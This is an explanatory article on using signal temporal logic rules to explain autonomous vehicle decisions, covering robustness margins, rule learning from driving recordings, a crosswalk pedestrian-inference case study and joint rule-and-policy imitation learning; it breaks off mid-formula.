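# Human-readable rules for explaining autonomous vehicle decisions

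## What a rule with a time window and a threshold says

An autonomous vehicle's software turns measurements from cameras and other sensors into steering, braking and acceleration. One way to explain what the software did is with a short logical rule about measurements over time, such as "at some moment in the last two seconds, the gap to the car ahead fell below 14 metres and the closing speed exceeded 7 metres per second". Researchers write such rules by hand or compute them from recorded driving. They use the rules to explain what a car inferred about the street around it or why it braked, and to support the case that it is safe. City streets matter most, because a parked van can hide a pedestrian until just before the car arrives. Most of this work uses signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language that combines limits on numbers with limits on time.

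The need for explanations grew as driving software changed. Engineers used to build it from separate modules for perception, planning and control, and could test each one where it passed its results to the next. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas et al., 2026) describes a shift over the past decade to end-to-end models, neural networks that learn from data to turn raw sensor readings directly into driving decisions. Companies such as Wayve already run them on public streets. These models have no separate modules to test. According to *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026), engineers now try to fix a fault by repeatedly altering the training data and retraining the network, guided mainly by best guesses.

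Some end-to-end models also produce a map of the space occupied by objects around the car, or a written line of reasoning. Gagvani and colleagues object that these outputs do not identify the internal features the planner used to choose its path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that the public evidence for end-to-end systems is still mostly benchmark scores, and that methods for proving properties of these systems lag well behind.

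A logical rule links quantities that anyone can measure, such as speeds and gaps, to what the vehicle did, so a reader can check it against a recording without knowing anything about the network. The rule doesn't show whether the network itself relied on those quantities, which is harder to determine.

### Signals, thresholds and windows

STL rules apply to a signal, which is a series of measurements recorded over time. *RTAMT* (2025), which describes a software library for checking these rules, treats a signal as a finite sequence of time-value pairs. A car that logs its speed ten times a second produces a signal, and if it also logs the gap to the car ahead, the signal has two components. The simplest rule compares one component with a fixed threshold, for example that speed is at most 13.9 metres per second (50 kilometres per hour). The comparison is true or false at each time step separately.

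A rule with a time window and a threshold compares a quantity, such as speed, with a limit. "Always" means the comparison must hold at every step in the window, and "eventually" means it must hold at least once. In *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023) write the speed limit as a rule that the speed is always below the legal maximum from the start of a traffic scenario to its end.

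The rest of the language is small. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes*, use a grammar with six forms. With words in place of the usual symbols, it is:

φ ::= μ | not φ | φ₁ and φ₂ | φ₁ or φ₂ | eventually(a–b) φ | always(a–b) φ

The letter φ stands for any rule and μ for a single threshold comparison. The vertical bars separate alternatives, so a rule is either a comparison or built from smaller rules with "not", "and", "or", "eventually" or "always". The numbers a and b are the first and last steps of the window, counted from when the rule is evaluated. Papers usually print F or a diamond for "eventually" and G or a box for "always".

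Any rule can go inside another, and the order of the operators matters. For example, "eventually(0–10) always(0–3) speed at most 0.5 metres per second", where the speed limit means nearly a standstill, describes a car that halts within ten steps and stays stopped for three more. With the operators swapped, "always(0–10) eventually(0–3)" describes a car that is never more than three steps from its next halt during the ten-step window, as in a traffic jam.

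*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses a version of the language in which a single comparison can combine several weighted measurements. For example, "gap minus twice the speed is at least zero" expresses the driver's two-second rule. Other versions include "until", for a condition that must hold until another becomes true, and operators that refer to earlier times, which suit an explanation given after the event.

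### By what margin a signal satisfies a rule

Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, objected that a yes-or-no answer suits physical measurements poorly. A value just over a limit and a value far over it count as the same violation, although sensor noise could explain only the first. They instead use a number called robustness, an idea they credit in its basic form to Fainekos and Pappas. The number is positive if the signal satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it, and its size is the margin. The calculation starts from the threshold comparisons and works outwards through the operators.

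| Form of the rule | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x(t) − c |
| x ≤ c | c − x(t) |
| not φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | the larger of the two values |
| always(a–b) φ | the smallest value of φ from t + a to t + b |
| eventually(a–b) φ | the largest value of φ from t + a to t + b |

A rule built with "and" or "always" fails as soon as one part fails, so its margin is the smallest margin among its parts. With "or" or "eventually", one success is enough, so the rule takes the largest margin instead.

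Suppose a car approaches a stop sign and logs its speed once a second: 8, 4, 0.2, 0.4 and 3 metres per second. The rule for a proper stop is that the car comes to a standstill and is still at a standstill one second later:

eventually(0–3) always(0–1) (speed ≤ 0.5)

| Step | Speed | Margin, 0.5 − speed | Smaller of this margin and the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| 1 | 4.0 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
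| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | −2.5 | (the record ends) |

The last column holds the value of the "always" part at each step. "Eventually" takes the largest of these values, so the robustness of the whole rule is 0.1, which means the car stopped by a margin of 0.1 m/s. If its speed in step 3 had been 0.9 instead of 0.4, the entries would have been −7.5, −3.5, −0.4 and −2.5, and the result would have been −0.4, a rolling stop. A second clause, "and always(0–4) (speed ≤ 10)", would have a margin of 2 on the original signal. "And" takes the smaller value, so adding this clause would leave the result at 0.1.

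Donzé and Maler state that if the margin is r, any other signal whose compared values differ from the original by less than r at every moment gets the same verdict. For the car at the stop sign, a speedometer error below 0.1 metres per second cannot change the verdict, but an error of 0.2 could.

The guarantee does not cover timing. If the same car brakes one second later, so that its log is 8, 8, 4, 0.2 and 0.4, the robustness is still 0.1. Another second of delay gives 8, 8, 8, 4 and 0.2, and the robustness drops to −3.5. The first two values, both 0.1, gave no indication that a further delay would break the rule. Donzé and Maler pointed out this limitation themselves and proposed a companion measure, time robustness, which measures how far events can shift earlier or later before the verdict changes. Time robustness may well be more useful for rules about reaction times, but most rule-learning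 methods build on the ordinary kind.

A rule's margin also depends on the units of measurement. In the rule about a 14-metre gap and a closing speed of 7 metres per second, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, one in metres and the other in metres per second. Converting the speed to kilometres per hour multiplies its margin by 3.6, which may make the gap's margin the smaller one. The conversion changes the rule's overall margin but not its verdict, so comparing the robustness of two rules requires knowing how their measurements were scaled.

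### Learning the rule from recordings

A person who writes an STL rule chooses its form, thresholds and time windows. In rule learning, also called STL inference or specification mining, a computer makes some or all of these choices. The standard problem starts with labelled signals, for instance 200 recorded approaches to a stop sign, of which an observer has marked 100 as proper stops and 100 as failures. The output is a rule that the proper stops should satisfy and the failures should violate. The measure of success is the misclassification rate, the share of signals that the rule puts in the wrong class. If 6 proper stops violate the rule and 4 failures satisfy it, the rate is 10 in 200, or 5 per cent.

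The problem is easier when the form of the rule is fixed in advance, as in the template "eventually(0–b) (speed ≤ c)", where only b and c are still open. Raising either number can only make this rule easier to satisfy. Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications*, explain how a search can use this property. If a recording satisfies the rule with c at 0.5, it also satisfies it with every larger c, so one check settles a whole region of candidate values. This shortcut doesn't work for templates in which raising a number can make the rule either easier or harder to satisfy. All the values that fit can be calculated exactly for those templates too, but the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

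Without a template, the computer must search for the rule's form as well as its numbers, and it may find a long rule that fits every quirk of the recordings without explaining them. One method in the survey by Bartocci and colleagues tries formulas in order of size and stops at the first whose misclassification rate is low enough, so the rule is no longer than necessary. Another evolves formulas through mutation and crossover and penalizes long ones.

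Researchers began by checking rules and later turned to finding them. Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced STL in 2004, with a program that checked simulated signals against a formula. By 2011 researchers were filling in formula templates automatically. A method from 2014 also learned the form of the rule, by searching a graph of formulas ordered from strict to permissive. From 2016 others built decision trees in which each fork tests a small STL formula, then translated the finished tree into one rule. Fan and Kong's *Survey of Signal Temporal Logic Specification Mining* covers 14 papers published since 2020. Six of them involve decision trees, and neural networks whose parts compute logical operators appear in 2023. TLINet, the learner in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, continues this approach by approximating the logic with smooth functions, so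 that a computer can adjust the formula in small steps.

Labels are expensive, and road data often lacks one class entirely, since a fleet may record millions of uneventful kilometres and no crash. Some methods therefore learn from positive examples alone. A lax rule, such as "speed below 500 kilometres per hour", would fit every example of city driving, so TeLEx, a tool that Bartocci and colleagues describe, looks for the tightest rule that all the examples still satisfy. With such a rule, a slight change to some threshold or window would produce a violation. Other methods need no labels. They either sort the signals into clusters and find a rule for each, or learn one rule for normal behaviour and treat any violation as an anomaly. The anomaly method assumes that abnormal signals are rare and look different from the rest, which is risky in traffic. If most drivers on a street roll through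 the stop sign, the method will learn that behaviour as normal. Where a simulator is available, a program can also search for a drive that breaks the candidate rule, add it to the examples and learn again. Even so, 11 of the 14 methods that Fan and Kong list depend on labels.

A set of rules can misclassify few recordings and still explain them badly. If 1 recording in 100 ends in a collision, a rule that never predicts one is wrong only 1 per cent of the time. And when there are more than two classes, a program can sort recordings correctly with rules that are false of them. Wang and colleagues use several formulas at once and specify which ones each class's recordings should satisfy and which they should violate. The program picks the class whose requirements the recording comes closest to meeting, so it can pick the right class even when the recording violates a formula it is supposed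 to satisfy. This is harmless if the program only has to sort recordings, but the formula is wrong as an explanation because it is false of the recording it should explain.

### Four things a rule can be about

Signal temporal logic (STL) defines how to write a rule, but not what the rule describes. For example, a rule's condition might be that the car in the next lane braked harder than 3 metres per second squared at some moment in the past two seconds. Researchers could attach at least three different conclusions to this condition, and evidence for one may be useless for another.

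If a rule's conclusion is "someone is crossing in front of that car", the rule is about the scene. It is right if a pedestrian was there, regardless of what the car applying the rule did next.

If the conclusion is "the ego vehicle brakes", the rule is about a decision by the ego vehicle, the one whose perception or behaviour is being explained. The rule is tested against the vehicle's policy, the function that maps what it observes to what it does. The rule should agree with the policy, but to be a faithful explanation it must also identify what produced the decision. For example, the neighbour and the ego vehicle may both have braked because a light turned red. A rule that mentions only the neighbour would then predict the ego vehicle's braking well without explaining it faithfully. To find out whether the neighbour affected the decision, someone has to change the neighbour's behaviour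 while keeping the light the same and see whether the policy still brakes.

If the conclusion is "the ego vehicle must begin to brake within one second", the rule is a safety requirement. A recording of a drive that breaks the rule shows that the car failed to meet the requirement, but it can't refute the rule. Anyone who disputes the rule has to argue about whether one second is the right limit.

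A rule can also describe what a driver is trying to do. "For ten seconds the speed stays below 5 metres per second and the distance to the parked cars stays below 1 metre" might pick out drivers looking for a parking space. Sensors don't record what drivers want, so the labels for such a rule have to come from instructions given beforehand or from somebody's judgement afterwards, and the rule can be no better than those labels.

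The field's terminology makes these kinds of rules easy to confuse. In formal methods, a "safety specification" is any rule of the form "something unwanted never happens". Mehdipour and colleagues point out that "stay in lane for all times" is a safety specification in this sense but not a safety requirement, since a car may have to change lanes to turn left. The kinds can also be combined. *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues, 2025) describes how to learn short STL rules that predict, from sensor data, when a vehicle is about to violate a safety property. The learned rules may miss violations, and, separately, the property that engineers specify may leave out a danger.

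### Rules from data and rules from law

Traffic law is the other main source of driving rules, and its formal versions can look exactly like learned rules. Mehdipour and colleagues review work that translates legal texts into temporal logic by hand. One group took rules for dual carriageways from the German version of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and wrote each as "at all times, if the premise is true, the conclusion must be true". Another formalised motorway rules from German regulations, the Convention and court decisions. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, report that the second group later formalised right-of-way rules at urban intersections. Encoding a whole traffic code is so laborious that researchers usually start with a subset.

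One sort of rule takes its numbers from recorded driving, and the other takes them from the law. On a street with a limit of 50 kilometres per hour where drivers routinely reach 57, a rule fitted tightly to their recordings puts the threshold near 57, which describes the drivers correctly but misstates the law. It is just as easy to mistake a legal rule for an explanation of how a car drove. The formula "always, speed at most 50" may hold throughout a drive and still explain nothing about it, if the car was slow because of a van in front.

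A statute may require a "sufficient" distance without giving a number, so whoever formalises it has to decide how many metres that is. Manas and colleagues consider robustness useful here because it measures the degree of compliance. That helps with comparing two drives, but the measurement still depends on the chosen threshold. Laws can also conflict, as when a driver has to cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist. "Rulebooks" deal with this by ranking the rules, so that a planner breaks the less important one.

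Researchers have begun to fill in some of these missing pieces from data. Mehdipour and colleagues describe one project that used driving data to learn the margin by which vehicles satisfy a set of predefined rules. Another collected crowd-sourced judgements on 92 traffic scenarios and compared a hand-made ranking of rules with rankings learned by a computer. In these hybrids, the form of the rule comes from the law, while a margin or a priority comes from what people did or preferred. A reader who sees only the finished formula cannot tell which parts came from the law and which from data.

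## A pedestrian inferred from another car's braking

The rule about a 14-metre gap and a closing speed of 7 metres per second is a rounded version of one that a computer learned in simulation. Aasi, Vasile and colleagues built the scene in CARLA, an open driving simulator, for *Classification of Time-Series Data Using Boosted Decision Trees* (2022). The ego vehicle and another car drive uphill in adjacent lanes towards an intersection without traffic lights, with an unmarked crosswalk just before it. The other car is always ahead, and together with the slope it blocks the ego vehicle's view of the crosswalk. The other car brakes to a stop if a pedestrian is crossing and otherwise drives on without slowing. The task is to work out from the other car's motion whether someone is crossing.

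A rule for this task describes the scene, and it can only work if the other driver reacts to pedestrians. Aasi and colleagues assume a "reasonable" human driver who obeys traffic laws. They recorded 300 runs of 500 time steps each, half of them with a pedestrian. Each recording contains the distance and relative speed between the two cars, both along the road and vertically. The ego vehicle accelerates at a constant rate, more gently than the other car, and the run ends when it comes within 8 metres of the intersection.

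### How the program builds a rule

The method starts from a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. Bombara and Belta (2021), in *Offline and Online Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Formulae Using Decision Trees*, made each question a small STL formula. Finding the best tree is NP-complete, meaning no known method does it quickly for every large problem, so their program picks the best question at each fork without looking ahead. *Learning Optimal Signal Temporal Logic Decision Trees for Classification* (2024) instead treats the search for the best tree as a single large optimisation problem. Aasi and colleagues keep the fork-by-fork approach and add ways to merge questions, combine several trees, and then discard most of those trees.

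Each question begins as one of two templates, called primitives. The first is "eventually(a–b), a measurement is above (or below) c", and the second replaces "eventually" with "always". The program tries every measurement with both "above" and "below", and looks for good values of a, b and c using particle swarm optimisation, a partly random search in which many trial settings move towards the best ones found so far.

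To compare questions, the program calculates how well each one separates the recordings with a pedestrian from those without. The simplest measure counts the recordings on the wrong side. Aasi and colleagues, like Bombara and Belta, weight each recording by the size of its robustness, so a mistake by a wide margin counts more than a narrow one. Suppose four recordings reach a fork. The two with a pedestrian satisfy the question by margins of 3 and 2. Of the two without, one correctly violates it by 4.5 and the other wrongly satisfies it by 0.5. The margins total 10, with 5 in each class, so putting all four recordings in one class would misclassify 50 per cent of the weight. The question reduces that to 0.5, or 5 per cent, a gain of 45 percentage points. If the last two margins were swapped, the gain would be only 5 points. Plain counting gives a gain of 25 points in both cases.

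Next, the program tries to merge a question with its best follow-up. For example, it merges "did the gap ever fall below c?" and "did the closing speed ever exceed d?" into "was there a moment when the gap was below c and the closing speed above d?" The merged question is stricter, because a small gap at one moment and a high closing speed at another would satisfy the separate questions but not the merged one. The program therefore searches for new thresholds and a new window, and keeps the merged question only if it separates the recordings better than the original. Two "always" questions merge in the same way. A branch stops growing at a set depth, or once 95 per cent of the recordings that reach it belong to one class. To write the finished tree as one formula, the program joins the answers along each path to a "pedestrian" verdict with "and", then joins the paths with "or".

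Small trees make mistakes, so the program grows several and combines them by boosting. All recordings start with equal weight. After each tree, the program raises the weights of the recordings that the tree got wrong and lowers the others, so that the next tree concentrates on the hard cases. If the mistakes carry a share ε of the total weight, the tree receives a vote of

α = ½ ln(1/ε − 1)

For ε = 0.1, the vote is about 1.1. The program then triples the weight of each misclassified recording and divides the other weights by three, so the misclassified recordings make up half of the total weight. Aasi and colleagues call the result boosted concise decision trees.

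The formula for α has no value when ε is zero, so a perfect tree receives a fixed vote of 100. If at least one tree is perfect, the program skips the vote and returns the perfect tree whose formula has the fewest operators. Otherwise the trees vote, which makes the explanation less exact. Aasi and colleagues write the combined result as all the trees' formulas joined with "and", but the vote can accept a recording that violates one of them.

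### What the extra trees added

Aasi and colleagues tested the method with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the 300 recordings into five groups, learned a rule from four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been used for testing. They limited trees to a depth of two questions. They also ran Bombara and Belta's program on the same data and computer. The error counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

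| Method | Test error | Recordings misclassified, of 300 | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tree | 1.00% | 3 | 7 min 10 s |
| 2 trees | 0.67% | 2 | 9 min 57 s |
| 3 trees | 0.33% | 1 | 14 min 52 s |
| 4 trees | 0.00% | 0 | 24 min 40 s |
| 5 trees | 1.00% | 3 | 24 min 49 s |
| 6 trees | 0.33% | 1 | 32 min 52 s |
| Bombara and Belta | 1% | 3 | 7.7 s |

A single tree already had zero training error in all five rounds, so boosting had no errors to correct. When a tree classifies everything correctly, the program multiplies every weight by the same number, and rescaling then restores the previous weights. The next tree faces the same task and can differ only because the particle swarm search is random. On this data, "four boosted trees" most likely means four attempts at the same search, from which the program keeps the shortest perfect formula.

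Keeping the shortest formula may help, but the errors don't fall steadily as trees are added. If the number of trees made no difference, so that all six settings had the overall error rate of 10 in 1,800, and the runs were independent, there would be about a 70 per cent chance that at least one setting made no errors in its 300 tests. This figure is rough because the runs share recordings. Aasi and colleagues also used the test errors to identify four trees as the best setting, so the 0 per cent is the best of six results.

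Boosting had more errors to correct on the group's other data set, 2,000 tracks of ships approaching a harbour. A single tree made mistakes in training and misclassified 0.95 per cent of the test tracks, while three trees misclassified none.

On the crosswalk data, the newer method classifies three more recordings correctly than Bombara and Belta's program, but takes about 190 times as long to run. Its running time of twenty-five minutes is no obstacle if the rule only has to be learned once. The form of its rules is a stronger argument for the newer method than the gain in accuracy.

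### The learned rule

In one of the five rounds with four trees, the program learned this rule for "a pedestrian is crossing":

eventually(370–485) (gap ≤ 14.01 and closing speed > 7.45)

In words, the rule is that at some step between 370 and 485, the ego vehicle is at most 14.01 metres from the other car along the road and closing on it at more than 7.45 metres per second (27 kilometres per hour). Aasi and colleagues interpret this to mean that the other car has stopped for a pedestrian while the ego vehicle is still approaching.

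The interpretation fits the simulation, but the formula contains no condition on braking. A parked car in the next lane or the end of a traffic queue would also satisfy it. The simulation had neither, so the program could not learn from the recordings to distinguish them from a car that had stopped for a pedestrian.

The rule draws a conclusion about the street, but it also depends on how the ego vehicle drives. The ego vehicle can close on a stationary car at more than 7.45 metres per second only if it is driving faster than that. A cautious car at 25 kilometres per hour would never trigger the rule, even with a pedestrian on the crosswalk. This never came up in the recordings because the ego vehicle followed a script and never slowed down. A car that acted on such a rule would change the measurements the rule uses. A later study of the same crosswalk learned a driving policy along with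 the rule.

### Metres compared with metres per second

We can calculate the robustness of this rule by hand, using four moments inside the window, half a second apart. The values are invented and describe an ego vehicle approaching a car that is braking to a stop.

| Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Gap margin, 14.01 − gap | Speed margin, speed − 7.45 | Smaller margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0 | 4.0 | −5.99 | −3.45 | −5.99 |
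| 17.4 | 6.5 | −3.39 | −0.95 | −3.39 |
| 13.8 | 8.0 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 9.5 | 9.0 | 4.51 | 1.55 | 1.55 |

The robustness is 1.55, the largest value in the last column, and it comes from the speed margin. If speeds were in kilometres per hour, that margin would be 5.58, and the robustness would instead come from the gap and be 4.51.

The change affects learning because the program weights recordings by their robustness. For a question about a single measurement, converting the units multiplies every recording's margin by the same factor, so the relative weights stay the same. For a merged question, the drive in the table would count almost three times as much after the conversion, while a drive whose margin came from the gap both before and after would count the same. The choice of units can therefore affect which thresholds the program selects and whether it accepts a merged question.

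Bombara and Belta state the margin's guarantee in terms of the largest difference in any component of the signal. A robustness of 1.55 therefore covers simultaneous errors of up to 1.55 metres in the gap and 1.55 metres per second in the speed. There is no reason to expect sensor errors of those two sizes to be equally likely.

Wang and colleagues avoid the dependence on units by rescaling each measurement to run from 0 to 1 over the training data before they compute robustness. Margins then depend on which drives are in the training data. If the recorded gaps range up to 50 metres, a margin of one metre counts as 0.02, and a single recording with a gap of 100 metres would reduce that to 0.01. Dividing each measurement by the typical error of its sensor would make the margin more meaningful, but requires knowing those errors.

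### Whether the warning comes in time

A correct inference helps only if the ego vehicle can still stop. A car travelling at speed v needs a constant deceleration of v²/(2d) to stop within a distance d. Suppose the other car has already stopped, so the closing speed is the ego vehicle's own speed, and the rule becomes true when the gap shrinks to 14.01 metres.

| Ego vehicle's speed | Braking needed, no delay | Braking needed after a delay of 0.5 s |
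|---|---|---|
| 7.45 m/s (27 km/h) | 2.0 m/s² | 2.7 m/s² |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 3.6 m/s² | 5.5 m/s² |
| 12 m/s (43 km/h) | 5.1 m/s² | 9.0 m/s² |

Two metres per second squared is ordinary braking, 5 is hard braking, and 9 is close to what tyres can manage on a dry road. The crosswalk is a little beyond the stopped car, which leaves slightly more room than the table allows, but at normal city speeds the rule still gives its warning late. Aasi and colleagues selected the rule for separating two sets of finished recordings, and answering earlier would not have improved its score on the impurity measure. A rule with a gap of 25 metres might have separated the recordings slightly less well but been more useful to a driver.

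### How much zero errors can support

When a rule makes no mistakes in n independent tests, its true error rate is below roughly 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. The 300 tests would put that limit at 1 per cent if they had all been of the same rule, but each of the five rounds produced its own. The printed rule was tested on only the 60 recordings held back in its round, so its limit is about 5 per cent. Roughly half of those recordings contained a pedestrian, so the limit for missed pedestrians is nearly 10 per cent.

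These limits apply to further runs of the same simulation, where the other car stops if and only if someone is crossing. On a real street, drivers also stop to park or to let out a passenger, and some don't stop for pedestrians. Pedestrians are also rarer than in the recordings, half of which include one. Suppose someone is crossing in 1 of every 100 approaches, and the rule detects all of them but gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other approaches. In 10,000 approaches, it would give 100 correct alarms and 99 false ones. The experiment can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, because a rule with that rate would have more than a one in five chance of giving no false alarms in 150 recordings.

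### Other rules that fit the same recordings

In one of its rounds, Bombara and Belta's program learned a different rule from the crosswalk data:

eventually(474–499) (height difference < 1.2) and eventually(0–499) (closing speed > 8.97)

The older rule uses the difference in height between the cars, while the newer rule uses the gap along the road. On a steady slope the two measurements shrink together, so either can show that the cars are close. The older rule's speed threshold is 20 per cent higher. It has one window at the very end of the recording and another that covers the whole recording, and it doesn't require the two conditions to hold at the same moment.

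The programs that produced these rules differ by three errors in 300, but the rules would give different results in other situations. If the ego vehicle approaches the stopped car at 8 metres per second, only the newer rule can report a pedestrian. On a flat road, the height difference is always close to zero, so the first half of the older rule would always hold, leaving only the speed condition.

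The scene's setup probably explains why such different rules work. With no pedestrian, the other car accelerates harder than the ego vehicle, so if they start at similar speeds it pulls away and the closing speed never rises above zero. With a pedestrian, the closing speed climbs to the ego vehicle's full speed. Many thresholds between zero and that speed would separate the recordings, so the data give little reason to prefer 7.45 to 8.97 or to 5. The two decimal places in 14.01 come from the search procedure and don't reflect anything about the street.

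The same is true of the ship data. In *TLINet*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained three versions of a neural network that can be translated into an STL formula. Each version classified every track correctly but produced a different formula. In these formulas, x and y are the ship's coordinates.

| Version | Learned rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | eventually(55–60) (x < 25.89) and always(0–16) (y > 23.77) |
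| 2 | eventually(58–60) (x < 31.00) and always(10–16) (y > 24.60) |
| 3 | eventually(49–55) (x < 37.05) and always(11–14) (y > 23.71) |

Li and colleagues read all three as "the vessel eventually reaches the port and always stays away from the island". Their shared form supports that reading, but the numbers fit it only loosely. The x threshold for the port varies by 11 units, and "always" in version 3 covers only four of about sixty steps, so a ship that turned towards the island at step 20 could still satisfy the formula.

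Testing rules under changed conditions can reveal differences between rules that perform equally well on the original data. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, each of five rounds of cross-validation produced a rule for recognising waves with a certain period. All five rules classified clean signals perfectly. After the researchers added random noise, two still made no errors, while the worst misclassified 3 per cent of signals. Researchers could test the crosswalk rules in the same way by varying the slope, adding parked cars or letting the ego vehicle slow down.

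### Windows that start with the simulation

The window from step 370 to step 485 is counted from the start of a run, when the simulator places the two cars at prepared positions, but a car on a street has no such starting point. An engineer could instead use a sliding window and check at every moment whether the condition held in, say, the last two seconds. That might work for this rule, since the older rule does nearly as well with a speed condition that covers the whole recording. It would need new tests, though, because a sliding window would include many stopped cars over a whole trip. Aasi and colleagues name recordings of different lengths as a topic for future work.

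Fixed windows also delay the answer. A rule that begins with "eventually" is confirmed as soon as its condition holds, but refuted only when the window closes. The rule can return "pedestrian" as early as step 370, but it can't return "no pedestrian" until step 485, just before the end of the run. The older rule can't return even "pedestrian" before step 474.

Aasi, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Time-Incremental Learning of Temporal Logic Classifiers Using Decision Trees*, addressed this delay with a method that gives a provisional answer while the recording is still growing. To find moments when a decision might be worthwhile, their program adds up the squared differences between every recording of one class and every recording of the other at each time step. It selects the steps where this total reaches a peak, a trough or an inflection point, and also the last step. For each selected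 step, it learns a small decision tree from recordings cut off at that point. A neural network then learns how much weight each tree's formula gets over time, using only formulas whose windows have already closed. The answer at any moment is the sign of the weighted sum of the formulas' robustness values.

The researchers tried this on the uphill street with a pothole added halfway up. The question is whether the other driver is "safe" or "aggressive". A safe driver brakes slightly at the pothole and stops for a pedestrian, while an aggressive one does neither. From 300 recordings of 477 steps, the program selected 11 decision times, the earliest at step 97. Learning took 812 seconds, compared with more than nine hours for a version that learned a formula at every step. The nine-hour version generally made fewer errors than the 11-formula version, while giving all 11 formulas equal weight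 led to more.

*Time-Incremental Learning from Data Using Temporal Logics* (Aasi, Cai and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, shows where the early answers come from. Until the first window closes, the program has no basis for an answer, so the researchers count its error as 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin. The learned weights begin to help noticeably only once the other car reaches the pothole, where the two kinds of driver first behave differently. In the original crosswalk scene, by contrast, the other car gives no sign of a pedestrian until it starts to brake, so no learning method can infer one before then.

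The two tasks are more useful together because the crosswalk rule relies on the other driver stopping for pedestrians, and the pothole gives the ego vehicle a chance to check this in advance. If the driver seems safe and doesn't brake at the crosswalk, the crosswalk is probably clear, but if the driver seems aggressive, the ego vehicle can't infer anything from the absence of braking.

An earlier answer needs a longer explanation. A reader would get up to 11 formulas, each with up to three conditions, and weights that change during the drive, instead of one sentence about a gap and a speed. The sum also adds margins in metres to margins in metres per second, so a formula can dominate the result partly because of its units.

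## Learning a driver's rule and a driving policy together

No car ever acted on the crosswalk rule from Aasi and colleagues' experiments. *Interpretable Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial STL Inference and Control* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar crosswalk and presents a method that learns an STL rule for how an expert driver responds to the other car, together with a policy that drives by that rule. Unlike the earlier rule, this one concerns the ego vehicle's decision and does not include the pedestrian.

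The method is a form of imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. This usually produces a neural network that copies the expert's actions, with no description of what the expert was doing. Liu and colleagues wanted a description that people could read and edit.

### Two networks and a growing set of bad drives

A program can translate the first network, the inference network, into an STL formula. The second, the policy network, keeps a memory of earlier steps and sets the ego vehicle's acceleration at each new one. Training runs in rounds:

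1. The program trains the inference network to find a formula that the good drives in the data satisfy and the bad ones violate.
2. It holds this formula fixed and trains the policy network to satisfy it by as wide a margin as possible.
3. It runs the new policy from fresh starting states, labels all the resulting drives as bad, adds them to the data and returns to step 1.

In step 2, the quantity to maximise is the average robustness over M simulated drives:

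(1/M) × (robustness of drive 1 + … + robustness of drive M)

For each drive, the program draws a starting state for the ego vehicle and takes the other car's motion from a recording. It then uses the equations of motion to compute the drive that the current policy would produce. The program can differentiate this calculation, so it can compute how a small change in each policy weight would alter the average. The other car follows its recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle does. That matters little for a car in the next lane, but it would be a poor model of merging, where drivers react to each other.

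The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another learns to tell them from the originals. The rounds end when the inference network can no longer reduce the misclassification rate to zero. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the policy's drives have become indistinguishable from the expert's, but the result doesn't prove that. A single drive that the formula can't separate from the expert's keeps the rate above zero, even if the formula still separates hundreds of others. There might also be a formula that would separate them all, but that the network can't express or the search can't find.

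The labels in step 3 also have a weakness, because the program marks every drive the policy produces as bad, whatever happened on the road. Late in training, many of these drives may be as good as the expert's, and the only formula that still separates the two may pick out a harmless habit. *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2024) avoided this by having a human expert label the policy's runs as safe or unsafe in every round. This takes the expert's time, and the method only fills in the thresholds of a template. An earlier version, *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2023), used an evolutionary algorithm to build the rules while the policy learned, but only in grid worlds.

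### Mistakes that nobody recorded

Examples of bad driving rule out formulas that are too permissive, but recorded examples include only the mistakes that someone thought to record. This can leave out a lot, as it does in the crosswalk data.

Liu and colleagues generated 800 drives in CARLA, each 57 steps long. Both cars start from a standstill, and the other car and fog hide the crosswalk from the ego vehicle. There are four groups of 200 drives:

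| | Pedestrian crossing, other car stops | No pedestrian, other car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Good drives | ego vehicle stops | ego vehicle keeps its speed |
| Bad drives | ego vehicle does not slow down | ego vehicle stops |

The bad drives cover both ways of making the wrong choice, but none shows the ego vehicle making the right choice and carrying it out badly, as it did under the first policy. When a pedestrian was on the crosswalk, the ego vehicle drove so fast that it stopped far ahead of the other car. The other car stops just before the crosswalk, so the ego vehicle probably stopped on the crosswalk or past it.

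Training a policy tends to expose such gaps, because any drive that satisfies the formula by a wide margin counts as a success, however odd it looks. The program added the fast drives to the data as bad examples, so the next formula had to exclude them. Over the second and third rounds, the policy's drives gradually became more like the expert's. The final formula keeps the ego vehicle below 5.55 in the middle of the run, which Liu and colleagues explain as a guard against the fast drives.

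### The learned rule, clause by clause

After three rounds, the program had learned this rule, where "other" and "ego" stand for the speeds of the two cars:

(always(45–47) other > 2.35 and always(20–57) ego > 1.31 and always(24–46) ego < 5.55)

or

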